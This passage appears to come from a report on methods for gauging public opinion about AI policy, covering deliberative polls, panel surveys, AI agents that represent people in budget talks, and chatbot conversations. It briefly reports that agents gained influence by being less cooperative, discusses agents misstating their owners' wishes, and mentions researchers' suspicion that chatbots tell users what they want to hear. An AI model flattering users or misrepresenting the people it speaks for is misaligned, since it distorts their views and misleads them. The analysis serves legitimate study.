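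The researchers combined each person's answers on 26 highly partisan proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Many participants' views moved a long way over the weekend, while the control group's hardly changed. On the harshest immigration proposals, for example, Republican opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points. By the following July, participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and their remaining change was no longer clearly different from the control group's. Their feelings towards the other party had also mostly reverted, according to PolicyEd, an educational site run by Stanford's Hoover Institution.

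Dropout from the later surveys probably doesn't explain the reversal. In each round, Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group on traits such as age, education and party, and the differences between the groups stayed about the same. Participants still followed the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to. The weekend's effect on their political engagement seems to have lasted longer than its effect on their policy views.

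A later event, held online, had more encouraging results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up describes how more than 500 people discussed election rules for a weekend or the equivalent, and what they thought about three months afterwards:

| Position | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
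| Oppose letting parties challenge voters at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make each state's chief election officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |

About half of the shift remained on the first three proposals and all of it on the last two. The lab concludes that opinion changes on voting and elections "largely persist". That may be too optimistic, because its summary includes only policy changes that had already passed a test for lasting effects against the control group, which would exclude any proposal on which opinion had drifted back. The summary also omits the control group's percentages and the number of participants who answered again. The shorter interval may explain much of the contrast with the 2019 event, whose participants had also been through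 most of a bitter election campaign.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is not undermined if participants later revert to their earlier views, since its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a fair defence if participants have merely forgotten what they learned. A jury's verdict is no worse if the jurors can't recall the evidence a year later. But participants may also change back because they have since heard a good objection that was missing from the briefing, in which case the original result deserves less trust. Repeating the factual questions in a follow-up and asking people why they changed their minds could help tell these cases apart.

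Even if participants return to their earlier views because they forget, the change matters to a government that wants a law to remain popular. The government cannot count on participants to still support the law next year, let alone the millions of people who never attended.

### Who has gone back to ask about AI

The University of Maryland's steady totals came from a different sample each time. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Schiff, Ahn and colleagues (2025) noted a lack of data tracking opinion on AI over time.

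*AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (De León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to survey a Dutch panel six times about AI and automated decisions in health, justice and the media. AlgoSoc had completed five rounds by May 2026, with around 4,000 people in each. Its public dashboard reports combined results, but researchers should be able to use the underlying data to track individuals and try the three-interview test. The *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, from Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, is part of another series that returns to the same people.

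The Pew Research Center, which draws its US samples from a standing panel, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. These figures describe the public as a whole, and tracking how individual panel members' views changed is difficult because Pew has repeated few of its questions. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for nine AI topics in four of the panel's surveys between 2021 and 2024. Only two topics appeared in three of the surveys, and the other seven appeared in two.

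In a study of chatbots in 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote a few sentences about how AI should behave. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of them back about two years later for *PRISM-X*, mainly to test personalised chatbots. They linked the new data to each person's original profile, so other researchers can check how individuals' stated preferences changed while AI use was spreading quickly. But almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and the preferences were about chatbots' behaviour, not the law.

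The other methods seem to have no published follow-ups on AI. Meta's forums and Taiwan's assembly on information integrity surveyed people straight after the discussion, and the Swiss citizens' assembly ended with an exit survey. Nobody appears to have gone back months later to the people who voted on Anthropic's constitution or played the Navy's game. The study of Intelligence Rising's players has yet to show whether any change in their views lasts.

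### When a changed answer is the better one

A person may support licensing AI models for years without ever hearing an argument against it. Her answer is stable, but it doesn't show what she would want if she knew the drawbacks. People in a panel may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

New facts, on the other hand, can be a good reason for people to change their answers. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, compared Swiss surveys from early 2022 and summer 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of answers calling the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The researchers analysed the two surveys as separate samples of about 1,500 people, so they cannot show who changed their mind or prove that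 ChatGPT was the cause. But if people became more cautious after seeing what AI could do, it would be a mistake to treat their earlier answers as more authentic.

An organiser can estimate how many people have really changed their minds by repeating a question twice, once within days and again after several months. Suppose 18% of people switch within days, when little relevant has happened, which implies a slip rate of 10%. After six months, 30% give a different answer from their first. If c is the share who have really changed their minds, then

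0.82c + 0.18(1 − c) = 0.30

The first term covers people who changed their minds and whose answers show it, and the second covers people who didn't change their minds but gave a different answer by mistake. The solution is c ≈ 0.19, so about 19% have changed their minds, well below the 30% who appear to have done so. The organiser could then ask the people who switched why they did. If many of them mention the same accident or the same new product, they were responding to events, and the later answers are the ones to use.

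## Experiments that compare procedures directly

Researchers can test whether different procedures produce different answers by assigning people to procedures at random, or by putting the same people through several. Interviewing people again after one procedure shows only whether their answers last. The first large trial of different kinds of discussion was about health care, and the experiments comparing games with surveys were also about subjects other than AI. Two experiments published in 2026 asked people about AI.

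### Four ways to discuss medical evidence

In 2012 the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded a trial with 1,338 people in four American communities. Participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to choose any treatment, regardless of the evidence on its effectiveness, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) describe the design and results in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*.

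Everyone received plain-language reading material on medical research, quality of care and costs. A control group of 377 people only read the material, for about an hour at home. The other 961 also took part in one of four kinds of discussion. In the table, knowledge is the average share of correct answers to seven questions, and the last column shows each format's effect beyond reading alone, adjusted for people's starting scores and backgrounds. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

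| Format | Time | Experts | Knowledge | Effect beyond reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 hour | None | 40% → 48% | |
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 2 hours in person | None | 40% → 52% | +4 points |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 hours by teleconference | Three, recorded | 37% → 47% | 0* |
| Community deliberation | 5 hours in person, 1 online | Two, online | 39% → 51% | +3 points* |
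| Citizens' panel | 20 hours in person | Seven, live | 36% → 53% | +7 points |

People who joined a discussion gained about 12 points on average, and people who only read gained 8. So roughly two-thirds of the gain would probably have happened without discussion, through reading and perhaps through taking the same test twice. In Meta's 2023 forum, a deliberative poll on AI, the effects of discussion and of the briefing papers can't be separated, because the control group received no briefing.

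Carman and colleagues give the combined effect of discussion on knowledge as 0.14, which equals the sum of the four formats' separate effects (0.04, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.07). The average effect is 3.5 percentage points, but the combined figure could easily be misread as an effect of 14 points. The combined figures for attitudes follow the same pattern.

### Differences between the formats

More hours did not reliably produce more learning. Two hours in person produced about as much learning as six hours that included a week of online exchanges. The two effects differ by one point and each has a standard error of two, so the results don't show that the shorter format was better, even though only its effect was statistically significant. Carman and colleagues compared each format with reading, and published some direct comparisons between formats in a separate report.

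The citizens' panel's seven-point lead over the online poll is harder to attribute to chance. Still, only 98 people attended a panel, in groups of 24 to 30, so one good facilitator could have noticeably raised the panel's result. Fishkin and Siu, who run deliberative polls at Stanford, co-wrote the paper and had no obvious reason to make the online poll look bad. But the online poll was a reduced version of a deliberative poll, with four 75-minute calls and recorded answers from experts, so its result does not show that a full weekend of deliberation teaches people no more than reading does.

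Attitudes changed less than knowledge. The trial compared each of the four formats with reading on six attitudes, and 6 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance would produce about one. None of the six effects was larger than 0.27 on a five-point scale. Only the citizens' panel made people more inclined to put evidence before preferences when choosing a treatment.

All the groups also discussed a case in which a large regional hospital had better results but a small local one mattered to the community. None of the formats significantly changed opinion on the three questions about this case. Carman and colleagues think the case was too complex, because following the evidence would have harmed the town. People's opinions may also have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out.

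The random assignment was imperfect. Of the people assigned to read, 91% took part, compared with 68% of those assigned to the online poll or the community deliberation. The organisers also put some late recruits, many of them not from minority groups, into the control group, and weighted the data to correct the imbalance.

### What carries over to AI rules

The trial's design is the part that applies best to AI consultations. Organisers could include a group that only reads the briefing, to learn whether the discussions are worth their cost. American Institutes for Research's *Public Deliberation* also reports that people learned similar amounts whatever their race, ethnicity or education. This is encouraging because the rules for AI are at least as technical as medical evidence.

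The effect sizes probably don't carry over to AI rules. Nearly everyone has been to a doctor, and participants rated the importance of knowing the evidence at 4.4 out of 5 before they began, which left little room for an increase. Opinions on licensing AI models are likely to be less settled. AI experts also disagree about facts more basic than those the trial's experts had to explain, so the choice of speakers could matter more.

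The trial provides less evidence on whether a different format would have led people to a different policy. According to *Understanding an informed public's views on the role of evidence*, participants considered evidence essential but thought personal choice or a doctor's judgement could override it. They also found evidence of harm more compelling than evidence of effectiveness. These conclusions combine all 76 groups, so they don't show whether the two-hour groups would have given the same advice as the 20-hour panels.

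### Sending an AI agent to the discussion

People who have no time for either format might let an AI represent them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 Americans, recruited through Prolific with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. The team comes from Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, and the University of Chicago.

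Each participant went through three procedures in random order. In each one, they helped divide a budget among four priorities on a randomly chosen AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

In the direct discussion, the participant exchanged messages with four AI agents playing invented people, while another AI drafted the budget. In the second procedure, an agent interviewed the participant and then took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed her, added four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget without any discussion. No participant talked to another human, so even the direct discussion was very different from a citizens' assembly.

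Participants rated their satisfaction with the direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the agent at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The calculation divides the agents' lead over the single AI by the direct discussion's lead, both measured in standard deviations:

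0.26 / 0.38 ≈ 0.68

These figures come from a questionnaire after each procedure. The percentage is 58% (0.33/0.57) using the ten-point ratings and 40% (0.08/0.20) using the ratings people gave during the procedures, so 68% is the most favourable of three possible figures. The result for fairness is stronger, because the remaining difference between the agent and direct participation could be due to chance.

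Participants also stated their own preferred budget before and after each procedure. It changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with the direct discussion and 13.9 with the agent. Some of that change is probably random, since few people would divide 100 points between four priorities the same way twice. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without a procedure in between, which would have helped measure this. The 1.5-point gap between the procedures is more informative, because random variation should affect both about equally. It suggests that people reconsider slightly more when they have to argue for themselves, but it is not evidence that they end up better informed.

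### How an agent gains influence

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI-generated characters replaced the humans being represented. They measured how close the group's final budget came to each character's preferred budget, using the same formula Hadfield and Konya used to compare samples with the world's population, but on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a character wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, for a total of 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

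The final budget came closer to a character's wishes if its agent had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Exaggerating those numbers worked less well than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, but arguing with logic or with personal stories made no clear difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less.

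Two people with identical views could therefore have different effects on a policy because one of them chose a stronger model or told her agent not to compromise. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Organisers could require everyone to use the same model and the same word limit. Anthis and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but nobody has tested whether this would equalise the agents' influence.

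### Why satisfaction does not show accuracy

A satisfaction score records how people felt about a procedure. Checking whether the procedure measured their preferences correctly requires comparing its result with what they want, or with what they would want after learning more. People can be satisfied with a procedure that misrecorded their preferences, or dislike an accurate one because it showed that most others disagreed with them.

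Participants also cannot easily notice an error in the total. Suppose every agent asks for ten points less than its owner wants for limits on government surveillance. Each owner may overlook the difference because the agent is polite and articulate, but the combined budget will be seriously wrong.

Several results from the experiment suggest that satisfaction depends on other things. Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more satisfied with being represented, relative to speaking for themselves. In the simulations, being less cooperative also gave agents more influence. Letting people choose the agent they liked most might therefore give less cooperative agents too much influence. Anthis and colleagues also found that how accurately people thought their agents had represented them explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between using an agent and taking part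 directly.

The researchers introduced the budget task because the simulated characters were too easily satisfied with policies written in ordinary language. Agents first wrote such policies in 1,000 simulated discussions, and the characters' ready approval ended every discussion at the earliest possible round. Like the popular statements on Polis that oblige nobody to do anything, these policies can please everyone without showing what anyone would give up.

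The health trial had a similar result. Participants in the online deliberative poll rated the event's value at 3.5 on a four-point scale and its effect on their opinions at 3.0, but they learned no more than people who stayed at home and read. All four formats scored between 3.5 and 3.7 for value, so the value ratings would have been little help in choosing between them.

People may accept a budget they dislike if they think the procedure was fair, which helps a government that has to carry the budget out. But fairness doesn't show that a procedure measures what people want, since drawing a budget by lot could also be fair without measuring anyone's preferences.

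A direct test of the agents would be fairly simple. The researchers could show a participant the discussion in which her agent spoke, ask her to divide the budget herself, and compare her answer with the agent's. They could also have two agents interview the same person separately and check whether the agents ask for the same things.

### Chatbot conversations and deliberative polls

People can also talk an issue through with an AI and then answer for themselves. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, March 2026) compared the effect of such conversations with that of deliberative polls. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The topics covered 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics came from Meta's forum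 on chatbots, and the rest concerned voting, energy, taxes and benefits.

Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss their topic with the chatbot, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who took part in them said the conversation had changed their views.

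Hewitt and colleagues found that average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the proposals on American politics and p = 0.01 for those on chatbots). They found no such match among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so the effect came from discussing the topic.

A p-value gives the probability that chance alone would produce a match at least as strong as the one observed. It does not measure how strong the match is. If these values came from an ordinary correlation test on about 30 proposals in each set, the correlations would be around 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. With a correlation of that size, more than a third of proposals would typically shift more than average under one method and less than average under the other. The true match may be closer, because random error in both sets of data weakens the correlation.

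The conversations also did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of participants' answers grew by about 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from the growth in the control group, whereas it shrank by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. A simpler possibility is that someone alone with a chatbot never meets anyone from the other party. A legislator who replaced the deliberative weekend with chatbot conversations might learn roughly which proposals gain support, but would not learn how far discussion can bring the parties together.

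The six models had similar effects on participants' opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities. This is another reason not to judge how a procedure affects people's answers by how much they enjoy it.

### Whether a deliberative poll is the right standard

Hewitt and colleagues treat a match with deliberative polls as a sign of good influence. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by the same researchers (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt), states the underlying assumption that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from information, reflection and discussion. This is a reasonable starting point, but the polls' own data give grounds for doubt.

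Some of the change would have happened without the event. At Meta's 2023 forum, people with extreme views tended to become more moderate, but so did controls who had only answered the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues measured this tendency at 0.56 among participants and 0.53 among controls. Two sets of completely random answers would score about 0.71. The forum's organisers therefore subtracted the control group's changes. Unless the standard makes the same correction, a chatbot can match it partly by reproducing changes that deliberation did not cause.

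The standard also depends on who attended. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume participants in another random sample would have changed their minds in broadly the same way. Averaging over many small groups makes this more plausible, but it doesn't correct for a slanted briefing. The proposals on chatbots come from a forum sponsored by Meta, and one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, was made by Meta. If the briefing and a model shared a bias in favour of the industry, the bias would improve the model's score.

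Not all the changes lasted, either. The proposals on taxes and benefits come from the 2019 event in Dallas, and its effect on opinions of the most partisan proposals had largely faded ten months later. A chatbot that did not change people's opinions on taxes and benefits might have come closer to what participants thought by the following summer.

Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a chatbot could move people in the expected direction with bad arguments, or in the opposite direction with accurate information that the poll left out. They therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls, but to examine the conversations when opinions don't move as expected or move the opposite way. This is much easier to defend, because it requires deliberative polls to be right in general, not on every proposal.
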